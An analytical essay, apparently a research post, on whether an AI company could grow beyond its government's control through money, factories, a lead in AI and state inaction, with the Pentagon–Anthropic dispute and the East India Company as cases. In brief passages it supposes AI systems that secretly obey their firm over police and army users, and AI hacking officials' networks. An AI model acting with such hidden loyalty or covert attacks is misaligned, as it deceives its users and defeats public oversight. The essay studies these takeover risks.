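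Tasks that machines can't do would also make Davidson's firm harder to conceal, because it would have to recruit people to do them, and those people would know where they worked. Binder argues that such tasks would slow an economy less than people expect, because if humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. But Davidson's firm has to grow 400-fold. At that ratio, it would eventually need 20 times as many people as its first $1 trillion of factories would have needed without automation.

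### What outsiders can see

Researchers already use satellite images to find and measure AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how they look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electricity substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. After the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched images of Madison County, found a large area of cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

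Permits provide much of the remaining information. Companies need air-quality permits for backup generators because they burn diesel, and the applications often include blueprints and the owner's name. The researchers can also estimate a site's power use from the number and size of its cooling fans. They think these estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time.

The method also works in countries that publish less. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a report on a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. The researchers estimate that the site has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mentions a model for tracking data centers, which the research firm SemiAnalysis sells to businesses. A government has better satellites than either group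 and can demand tax records and electricity bills.

Large gaps remain. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range from 30% to 79%. It misses many sites below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a lot of compute. Amazon's standard building can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. Researchers often can't tell who uses a site, so a firm that leased space in many data centres would be harder to track than one that built its own.

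These gaps might hide a firm's extra research compute, but they could hardly hide a trillion-dollar industrial base. Epoch AI's *Data centers* covers 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of power capacity for computing. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, $1 trillion would pay for about 26 gigawatts, far more than the 96 sites have together. Robot factories would look different from data centres, but they would also need land, power and deliveries.

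Construction also takes time. The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years. Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, reports that the shell alone takes 18 to 24 months in most of the United States and that the average wait for power is four years. A firm can avoid the wait by installing its own gas turbines, but these need an air-quality permit. Neighbours may also object. Lordstown, where OpenAI's Stargate project is building one of its sites, has banned future data centres, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand*.

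These times are very hard to reconcile with monthly doublings. If each factory took a year to build, a firm whose capital doubled every month would have to start work each month on about 4,000 times as much capital as it already owned. It could double its capital every month only if it could finish a factory in weeks. Far better AI might make this possible, but no present construction project is nearly that fast.

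### Robot production in 2026

Humanoid robots are the closest thing on sale to a general-purpose physical worker, and even their open sales are hard to count. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three totals for the first half of 2026. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 worldwide and Counterpoint Research more than 22,000, while a Chinese industry alliance counted more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. With counts this far apart, a secret order for a few thousand robots might go unnoticed, but an order for several million would be noticed.

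Shipments of humanoid robots are growing quickly. In August, Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) projected more than 50,000 for the year, about three times the total for 2025. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports Counterpoint's later figures of more than 16,000 in the third quarter and more than 38,000 in the first nine months.

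At $30,000 each, $1 trillion would buy about 33 million robots, which would take more than 600 years to make at the 2026 rate. If production kept tripling every year, companies would be making that many a year in about six years. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives a much lower forecast, from 60,000 robots in 2026 to 500,000 in 2030, or a doubling about every 16 months.

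Few of these robots do factory work. By Counterpoint's count, more than 60% went to entertainment, research or collecting training data, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. TechNode puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70%, perhaps because it counts robots rented for shows as commercial.

As TechNode's title indicates, almost all the robots came from China. An American firm that wanted millions would have to buy them from companies that answer to a rival government, or make its own, as Tesla is trying to do. *特斯拉人形机器人产线双线推进，马斯克称“量产爬坡史上最难”* (胡, 2026) reports that in July Tesla was installing a production line in California with a planned capacity of 1 million robots a year, and preparing one in Texas with a long-term capacity of 10 million. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said that no product had been harder for Tesla to bring into mass production. Almost every part is new,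 and there is no supply chain for them.

Progress on Optimus has been slower than Tesla hoped. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports for the news site Electrek that Musk blames the robot's hands, durability and AI. The project also shows how production plans become public. 胡 cites earlier media reports that Tesla had told its suppliers to be ready to make parts for 1,000 robots a week by September and for 2,000 to 2,500 a week by the end of the year.

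### How long AI will need people

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in Asterisk magazine, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated a more demanding milestone. They discussed when AI would be "self-sufficient", meaning that it could run and expand its own mines, factories and power plants even if every human died. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee puts the chance of it happening within 20 years below 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

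Lee has written about robots for years, and they have usually taken longer to arrive than he expected. Six years before the debate, he saw small wheeled robots delivering lunches at a university and thought they would soon be everywhere. They worked well, but they still aren't everywhere. He thinks humanoid robots are much further from being ready, because their hands are crude and they break down too often. A robot isn't worth buying if it has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor. Once someone has a prototype with all the abilities of a human body, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable robots.

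He also worries about knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left only the machines and textbooks, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

Cotra replies that today's robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware, so better AI could make existing machines much more useful. Companies would also have a strong financial reason to train AI on the unwritten skills of chip workers, and a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Tesla's trouble with its robots' hands and durability is some evidence for Lee's view, although Musk also blames the AI.

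A firm would not have to be self-sufficient to surpass its state, but the people it employed would have to keep working for it during a confrontation with their own government. Cotra guesses that AI now depends on the work of tens of millions of people. Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs and hire people for the rest, which might mean keeping someone at a particular mine in Chile. If he is right, a lead of a few months would end long before the firm could do without such people.

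If Cotra is right, the figures for 2026 may make the firm's task look harder than it would be. Many companies would be automating mines and factories as AI improved, so a firm that pulled ahead several years from now could start with far more robots than anyone can buy today. But its rivals and its government could buy those robots too.

### Hiding the purpose of a building

Satellites can find a building more easily than they can reveal what its owner intends to do with it. Amazon, SpaceX, Oracle and Microsoft own the four largest AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks, and the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Officials who noticed another enormous site would therefore have little reason to suspect its owner. A factory making 10 million robots a year might look like Tesla's, and its owner could later use a software update to give the robots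 different work.

The Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs, is the best historical test of whether anyone can hide construction on this scale. It began in 1942, employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion, a little under 1% of annual US output at the time. More than four-fifths of the money went on the plants that made uranium and plutonium. One of its new towns, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, grew to about 75,000 people. Most Americans first learned what these places were for on 6 August 1945, after the United States bombed Hiroshima.

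The project shows that a great many people can build something without knowing what it is. Local residents knew that the army had taken over the land and that thousands of workers had arrived. Most of the workers knew only their own jobs.

But the state was hiding the Manhattan Project from others, and it used powers that no firm has. The army forced families to sell their farms. The Treasury lent more than 13,000 tonnes of silver for the project's magnets. Only a few members of Congress knew what the project's funding was for. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked newspapers and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy. When a Senate committee under Harry Truman began to ask about the spending, the secretary of war persuaded Truman not to pursue it. A firm hiding a project from its government would have to deceive the kinds of institution that kept the Manhattan Project secret.

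Even with all this help, the project didn't stay secret from the Soviet Union. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that those countries must be working on a bomb. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed details of the bomb to Soviet intelligence while working at the Los Alamos laboratory.

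An AI firm might need far fewer people than the Manhattan Project did, which would remove one source of leaks. But $1 trillion is about 3% of what the United States now produces in a year, more than three times the Manhattan Project's share, and the firm's factories, unlike Oak Ridge in the 1940s, could be photographed from orbit. This suggests that a firm could hide what its factories were for, at least for a while, but not that they existed. It would then depend on officials either not investigating the factories or deciding not to act.

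### Using other people's factories

A firm could avoid much of the construction by putting its AI in charge of existing workers and factories. Cotra and Lee discuss an arrangement in which AI directs people who wear cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can affordably do everything people do, although he hopes people would refuse to work that way.

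In an example from Davidson's main essay, an American company's AI shows German workers how to use their existing machines to build better ones, including robots. The German owners may keep most of the gains if several AI companies compete for the work, but a sole provider can charge a monopoly price and keep most of the gains itself. In both cases, the new robots and the robots they go on to build are in Germany.

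The firm would attract less attention because it would need few new buildings, but it would have much less control. The German government could seize the robots, and their owners could stop cooperating if the firm fell out with Washington. Davidson asks whether AI companies could use their profits to buy most of the world's physical capital over time. They might, but the owners would have to agree to sell, and competition authorities in many countries would examine the largest purchases.

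The firm could also divide an order among many suppliers so that none knew what the finished product was. This might work for a few thousand drones, since the parts are common and the firm could assemble the drones in an ordinary warehouse. It would be much harder for tens of millions of robots. The leak of Tesla's weekly targets suggests that large orders do not stay secret for long, even when each supplier knows only about its own parts.

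### Power that needs little construction

A firm could gain some kinds of power with hardly any new buildings. If its AI could break into almost any computer system, it could attack from the data centres it already used. Binder notes that the US government restricted the export of Fable 5 because its hacking abilities were so strong. With a much better model, a firm might read officials' messages, shut down payment systems or disable the networks an army uses to coordinate its forces.

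This would give the firm great influence, but it might not be enough to surpass the state, because hacking doesn't physically stop police officers from entering a data centre or engineers from cutting off its electricity. The firm could threaten so much damage that the government would rather give way, but to make the threat believable, the firm would have to reveal at least some of its abilities. The government could then disconnect important systems, repair others and ask the firm's rivals for help. The threat would work best if the firm had a very large lead and the government had little time to prepare.

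Biology could weaken the argument about construction further. Cotra suggests that superintelligent AI might begin in an ordinary laboratory, directing people and robots to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. These might multiply much faster than factories can. Cotra finds this hard to rule out with much confidence. Lee agrees that enough intelligent AI would probably find something, but thinks it might take decades.

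A firm would need to build the least on the first of Cotra's routes, where the police and the army depend on AI that secretly obeys the firm. These forces already have vehicles, weapons and buildings, so the firm could gain control of physical force without building any factories. The police and the army could use the AI openly, but the firm would have to hide the AI's loyalty.

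## Growing in the open and relying on the state not to act

A firm could avoid many of these problems by hiding nothing. It would sell its best model to anyone who could pay, publish its accounts and build its factories under its own name. Customers would pay for the research, investors would see results before they put in money, and employees would have no secrets to leak. Satellite photographs would show officials only what the firm had already announced.

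Even if the firm grew in the open, its suppliers could still switch off its chips, and its rivals could buy its best model and learn from it, which would make a long lead harder to keep. Openness would also create a new conflict, because the firm would have to grow until its government could no longer stop it, while officials would have plenty of warning and more reason to act as it grew. The firm would therefore need them to hold back because they were too slow, too divided or too dependent on its AI.

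### The escape velocity argument

In August 2026 the forum post *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* set out how a firm might win such a race. Above a certain level of power, which the post calls escape velocity, the firm's growth would sustain itself whatever anyone else did. The firm wins if it reaches that level before those it threatens can recognise the danger, combine and respond. If the firm's power must grow by a factor F, and grows by a fraction g each month, it wins when

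ln(F) / ln(1 + g) < months to recognise + months to combine + months to respond

A firm that grows openly makes the danger easier to recognise, so it has to grow faster than a secretive one to win. If it needed ten times its present power, it would take about 18 months growing at 14% a month, but only seven at 39%.

The argument has four main premises:

1. AI can replace most workers, so big firms no longer lose to smaller and nimbler ones.
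2. Self-improving AI lets its owner gain power faster than any organisation has before.
3. Beyond some level of power, opponents can no longer reverse the firm's growth.
4. Opponents take longer to combine and respond than the firm takes to reach that level.

The first premise concerns an old limit on company size, the difficulty of coordinating large groups of people. According to the post, AI agents should ease this because they communicate so quickly. A commenter added that copies of one firm's AI might trust each other more than they trusted another firm's AI, which would favour the largest firm. Both points are plausible, but they only suggest that a huge firm could run smoothly, and police could still enter its buildings.

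The third premise is hard to test because the post doesn't give a threshold for escape velocity. It suggests watching a company's revenue growth, but revenue is a poor measure of the power to resist a state. Walmart takes in roughly $700 billion a year, about ten times as much as Anthropic, and still has to obey court orders.

The post relies on wars between states to support the fourth premise. Napoleon's France, Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan all did well at first because they moved faster than their opponents could combine, and lost after their expansion slowed. Even the United States and the Soviet Union fought on the same side. But a firm starts out under a state that already has courts and police and could act without first building a coalition, though disagreements between its branches might slow it down.

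Other companies may also respond sooner than governments. The post interprets Meta's price cuts and large AI companies' joint support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as early attempts to contain Anthropic. If they work, they will reduce the revenue that the firm's growth depends on.

### Five months of revenue growth

The post's main evidence for the second premise is that Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months, or 39% a month. It also says that Amodei thinks revenue of around a trillion dollars is possible within one or two years, and that a firm's annual revenue could grow from $10 billion to tens of trillions in under four years.

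Revenue growth later slowed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, puts third-quarter revenue at $17 billion, and Anthropic's accounts imply about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. Revenue therefore grew by more than 140% in the second quarter but by 47% in the third, or about 14% a month.

The table shows how long Anthropic would take to reach two much larger sums, starting from its third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year. The last row illustrates what would happen if growth slowed further.

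| Growth per month | Time to $1 trillion a year | Time to $10 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 39%, the rate in the post | 8 months | 15 months |
| 14%, the third-quarter rate | 21 months | 39 months |
| 6%, or about 20% a quarter | 3.7 years | 6.8 years |

If Anthropic's revenue kept growing 39% a month, it would exceed the world's annual output, roughly $120 trillion, in less than two years. Growth at that rate therefore has to end soon. But the slowdown does not refute the post's more modest claims. At 14% a month, revenue would still reach a trillion dollars a year within two years, and that rate is only slightly below the roughly 15% that the post's four-year path requires.

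None of these rates is certain to last. If growth kept slowing as sharply as it did between the second and third quarters, revenue would level off at about $91 billion a year. That forecast is no more reliable than the others, because it is also based on a few months of data. Mowshowitz thinks growth probably picked up again in the fourth quarter.

Anthropic bases its compute orders on slower growth than it expects, and it would need far more compute to bring in a trillion dollars of revenue a year. If compute still cost 58 cents for every dollar of revenue, Anthropic would pay $580 billion a year, about five times the average it has arranged to pay each year to 2030.

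### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Officials may be too slow to stop a firm that grows openly, or the government may need the firm's AI too much to risk a fight. In Davidson's scenario, the firm deliberately makes the government over-reliant on its services. But a government that relies on a supplier it cannot control also has a strong reason to take control of that supplier or replace it. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, tried to do both with Anthropic.

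The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon asked for a new contract term that would make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

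On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

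The two threats make sense together as responses to the Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic, since the first would have replaced the company as a supplier and the second would have taken control of it. But because the first implied that Anthropic was dangerous and the second that it was essential, the district court took them as evidence that the Pentagon did not really fear sabotage.

Anthropic refused, and on the afternoon of 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during the phase-out. Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this ban covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, from which Anthropic rents much of its compute, so it could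 have done far more damage than the loss of a $200 million agreement.

The Pentagon still wanted a deal. Scientific American reports that OpenAI announced an agreement for classified military networks within hours of the blacklisting, then added limits on surveillance after a backlash. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, his under secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic sued five days later.

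The courts have divided over the case, partly because Hegseth used two different laws. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the measures before her, and in August she ruled against the government. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process, and that Hegseth had no authority to impose the wider boycott. She did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude.

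In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges as weighing "financial harm to a single private company" against the military's need for AI during a war. On 25 September the same court upheld the designation by two to one. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that an "overly constrained" model might stop working during an operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, argued that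 the law did not cover a supplier that openly enforced its own restrictions.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from military contracts, but Lin's ruling still blocks the wider ban.

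### How much protection dependence gave

The Pentagon's dependence on Claude slowed its break with Anthropic. Before the ban, an official told Axios that cutting ties would require "an orderly replacement" (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the military kept using Claude in the war after Trump's order. The military had built Claude into Maven, a system that analyses intelligence.

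But the delay lasted only months. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September Michael said the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models, and had moved Maven months earlier. By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). That was about seven months after the ban, roughly one month later than planned.

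Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of who was right in the dispute, and that the Pentagon would now use several. In 2025, Forethought had recommended buying critical AI from multiple independent providers to protect against coups. It will now be harder than it was in 2025 for a firm to make the US military depend on it alone.

Michael told reporters that troops liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude, but he had good reason to make the change sound easy. Another US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official mostly blamed the government's platform, which did not let staff build AI agents or use AI in their email. Neither remark measures how much military performance suffered.

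The district court also found that Anthropic had very little power over the Pentagon's existing copies of Claude. The company could not see how the military used them, change them or shut them down, and its two restrictions were only promises in a contract. It could refuse to supply new models, but a customer with other suppliers could do without them. Cotra's double agents would be far more dangerous, because the firm could influence them after delivery without threatening anyone.

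Mythos is the best evidence that a government's dependence on a firm can protect the firm. No model on general sale could match its ability to find software flaws, and the government was more willing to bargain when it could not get that ability elsewhere. Within ten days of the model's announcement in April, senior White House officials were discussing cooperation with the company that Trump had banned, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use the model.

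The same ability led to tighter control through June's restrictions on foreign access. As the firm's lead grows, it is better protected from the state, but the state also has more reason to act against it. When several firms sell similar models, the state can replace any one of them. It may lose too much by replacing a firm that is far ahead, but it also has more to fear from leaving that firm alone.

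In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues for control, writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but argues that the military faces too much uncertainty if a supplier of critical AI keeps control over its lawful uses. On this view, a firm that makes itself indispensable gives up part of its right to refuse.

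The escape velocity post interprets Anthropic's success in its disputes with the government as a sign of unusual bargaining power. This interpretation has a bigger problem than the September ruling, which came after the post. Anthropic kept its two restrictions by giving up the Pentagon as a customer, and the government never used the Defense Production Act to remove them. Anthropic avoided the wider boycott because a federal judge blocked it and officials complied. It had not surpassed the state, because it still depended on the state's courts to protect it.

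The dispute suggests that the government's buying power matters less as a firm grows. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. Yet its quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first quarter and the third. An agreement worth $100 million a year is about 0.15% of what Anthropic now earns. To put significant pressure on the firm, officials would have to target its chips, its other customers or its permission to operate.

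### How fast Washington reacts

Some officials wanted broader measures than a ban on one supplier. In early June, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, Trump had still not issued an expected order that could make firms share new models with regulators before release. Senator Bernie Sanders had just proposed a public fund that would receive half the shares of large AI companies, and Senator Elizabeth Warren had just proposed a tax on data centres. Sanders's plan would turn a firm's success into public ownership, which shows how visible growth can attract demands for control.

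The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October Trump announced a federal AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests the White House saw advanced AI at least partly as a security matter. A task force can gather information and coordinate agencies, but announcing one doesn't restrain any firm.

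Congress was further behind. By 4 December its members had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is willing to accept evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

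The table compares these delays with how much Anthropic's revenue would grow in the meantime.

| Government action | Time | Growth at 14% a month | Growth at 39% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the Pentagon's ultimatum to the federal ban | 3 days | 1% | 3% |
| From Fable 5's launch to limits on foreign access | 3 days | 1% | 3% |
| From the ban to the end of the Pentagon's use of Claude | About 7 months | 2.5-fold | 10-fold |
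| From passing the SAFE AI Act to most of its measures | 18 months | 10-fold | Almost 400-fold |

The executive can give orders much faster than a firm can grow. Replacing the firm's products takes significant time, and a fast-growing firm could change completely before a new law took effect. A firm growing in the open would therefore benefit most if the government left the problem to Congress.

US officials who act too quickly against a firm risk losing in court. Lin ruled against the February measures partly because officials had announced them before giving Anthropic a chance to respond. That protects firms, but the protection might weaken when a firm most needed it. The appeals court gave great weight to military needs during a war, and judges might defer even more to officials who had good evidence that a company was becoming too strong to control.

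### The English East India Company

The escape velocity post mentions the East India Company only in passing, as one of history's failed attempts at global dominance. The Company is a much better comparison for an AI firm than Napoleon is, because it was a private company that grew openly under its own state's law and acquired an army.

Elizabeth I granted the East India Company its charter in 1600, with a monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. Later charters let it keep troops and make war. In 1757 about 3,000 of its soldiers defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, helped by a conspiracy among the ruler's commanders. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave the Company, which had shareholders in London, the right to collect taxes from millions of people in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa.

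The British state noticed and wanted a share, and in 1767 the Company agreed to pay it £400,000 a year. The government also collected large customs duties on the Company's imports. Many members of Parliament owned Company stock, and men who had grown rich in its service bought seats. The Company thus had much of what an AI firm growing in the open would hope for, since the government profited from its growth and it had friends among the legislators who would have to vote to restrain it.

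The Company still ran out of money. It spent heavily on its army, famine struck Bengal in 1769–70, and unsold tea piled up in its London warehouses. In June 1772 a London bank failed, setting off a credit crisis. The Company could no longer borrow what it needed or pay the government what it owed, so it asked for a rescue.

Parliament lent the East India Company £1.4 million in 1773 and limited its dividends until it repaid the loan. The Regulating Act of that year created a governor-general and council for Bengal, provided for a royal court in Calcutta, and made the directors show ministers their correspondence from India about revenue, war and administration. Having come to depend on the Company, the government did not let it collapse, but used the rescue to gain more control over it.

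Parliament strengthened its supervision of the Company in 1784 by creating a board of ministers, but the Company kept conquering territory, and its army is usually estimated at more than 200,000 men by the early 1800s. The Company lost its monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and the rest of its trading role in 1833. The Crown took over its government of India in 1858, after the great rebellion of 1857. The state took 16 years after Plassey to impose its first serious controls and a century to take over completely.

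An AI firm that grew as openly might be similarly vulnerable. It would still have to pay its suppliers if its customers left, and a government that rescued it could demand seats on its board or access to its models. But a firm with reserves as large as Anthropic's might never need a rescue.

The location of the Company's army is a more important problem for the comparison. Its soldiers were in India, while its directors, shareholders and main market were in London, within easy reach of the law. It could defeat Indian rulers but could not resist a British court. A frontier AI firm also has its offices and many of its data centres in its host state, but any fighting machines it acquired might be there too. The Company's history is not evidence of whether Britain could have controlled an equally strong army based in England.

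The Company's army also consisted of people. Its British officers might have refused to fight their own king, and its Indian soldiers had their own loyalties and grievances, as the rebellion showed. AI systems trained to obey a firm might have no such loyalties or grievances. Events could also move faster with AI. Letters between London and Calcutta took months, but Parliament had years to respond to each conquest. Modern officials get news at once, but in the fastest AI scenarios they would have only months to act on it.

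### Taking over the state instead

The Company had friends in Parliament, which suggests that a firm's leaders could also try to escape state control by taking over the government instead of becoming stronger than it. They might do so gradually, through money, appointments and officials' reliance on their advice, or suddenly, through the kind of coup that Forethought describes.

This is capture rather than outgrowing the state, because the state keeps its power to compel and only the people who use that power change. If the leaders' opponents regained office with the courts, police and army intact, they could still fine the firm or break it up, whereas a firm that had outgrown the state could ignore them.

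Capturing the state would be easier in some respects. The firm's leaders would not need a trillion dollars of factories, since the government already has an army, and they could use public money and legal powers to hold back rivals. They would benefit from a strong state, whereas a firm trying to outgrow its state would want a weak one. But they would need allies inside the government, or AI systems that officials trusted, and these allies might keep the power for themselves.

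The escape velocity post predicts something close to this if the leading firms remain evenly matched. In a reply to a commenter, its author guessed that the most powerful group would then consist of people in the US government and a few important developers in the AI companies. Such an alliance could dominate everyone else without any firm having surpassed its state.

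## Whether the conditions can hold at the same time or one after another

Showing that a firm could meet each condition separately is only weak evidence that it could surpass its state, because the firm needs all of them together and each has to last long enough to be useful.

### How likely the conditions are together

Suppose that four conditions each have a probability of 0.5: money, physical production, a lead in AI, and no effective interference. This figure and those in the table are illustrations, not estimates.

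| How the four conditions are related | Probability that all four hold |
|---|---|
| They are independent | 0.06 |
| Nobody knows how they are related | Anywhere from 0 to 0.5 |
| Very capable AI makes all four likely | 0.33 |
| Very capable AI makes three likely and non-interference unlikely | 0.04 |
| Two of them exclude each other | 0 |

If each of the four conditions has a probability of 0.5 and they are independent, the probability that all four hold is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.06. If they are related, it could be as high as 0.5, which would happen if the four always held or failed together. It can't be higher, because all four cannot hold more often than any one of them does.

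A shared cause can bring the answer close to that upper limit. Suppose very capable AI is as likely as not, and each condition has a 90% chance of holding with it and a 10% chance without it. Each condition still has a probability of 0.5 overall, but the probability of all four becomes

0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.33

This figure is five times what it would be if the conditions were independent, which supports taking these scenarios seriously. The same AI that put a firm ahead could also attract investors and run its factories, so a firm that met one condition would probably find the others easier to meet.

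But very capable AI might also alarm the government. If it still made the lead, the money and the factories likely, but cut the chance of non-interference from 90% to 10%, the probability of meeting all four conditions would fall to about 4%, which is lower than if the conditions were independent. The probability therefore depends heavily on how governments react to such a firm. Anthropic's experience in 2026 is mixed evidence, since Mythos made Washington more willing to bargain with the company but also more determined to control who could use its models.

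The shared cause also has to favour one firm. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report on AI systems that might seek power for themselves, distinguishes very fast AI progress from anyone getting far ahead. Rivals might advance just as quickly, in which case very capable AI would help a firm to run factories but would not give it a lead.

Most conflicts between the conditions make it less likely, but not impossible, that a firm will meet them all. Suppose a firm has a 50% chance of keeping its best model secret and a 50% chance of finding enough money. If these were independent, it would have a 25% chance of doing both. If secrecy cut its chance of finding the money to 20%, its chance of doing both would be 10%.

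### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying many probabilities can make almost anything look unlikely. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance of passing each one, or about 2% overall, and Trump won the nomination.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, used this as his main example of a common error. By the time he wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky thinks people who reason in this way tend to make three mistakes:

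- They don't revise their view of the later stages enough when they imagine that the earlier ones went well.
- They forget that there may be other ways to reach the same outcome.
- They avoid giving any stage a very high probability, so each stage they add makes the outcome look less likely.

The conditions for surpassing a state partly depend on one another, so a critic who multiplies their separate probabilities might underestimate the chance that a firm meets them all. A firm that had held a monopoly on frontier AI for months would probably find it much easier to raise a trillion dollars than any firm would today. Money and compute are also partly the same condition, since a firm with enough money can usually rent chips, so multiplying a probability for each counts some of the same difficulty twice.

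The firm may also have several routes to choose from. If four routes each had a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work could be as high as 20%, but it would be only 5% if all four would succeed or fail together.

Other writers doubt that reasoning in stages is a fallacy. *Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, a short summary of Yudkowsky's argument, calls the fallacy "purported" and accepts that Silver may have been right to give Trump a low chance in advance. On its account, Silver's mistake was to imply that the last two stages would still be so hard for a candidate who had passed the first four. A comment on Yudkowsky's post quotes a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting study, who recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

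Carlsmith's argument has several stages, and he warns of much the same biases as Yudkowsky does. As a partial check, he restated the argument with fewer premises, but he notes that using very few premises "risks hiding conjunctiveness, too". For example, "an AI company outgrows its government" hides the assumptions that the company has a lead, a great deal of money and a huge number of machines, and that the government fails to act.

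A later dispute shows how hard the error is to avoid, even for someone who knows about it. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog divided the argument that AI will kill or disempower everyone into five stages and arrived at a probability of 2.6%. He said he had assumed at each stage that the earlier ones had gone badly, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that saying this isn't enough. Giving humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years sounds reassuring but implies a 63% chance that it won't survive the century.

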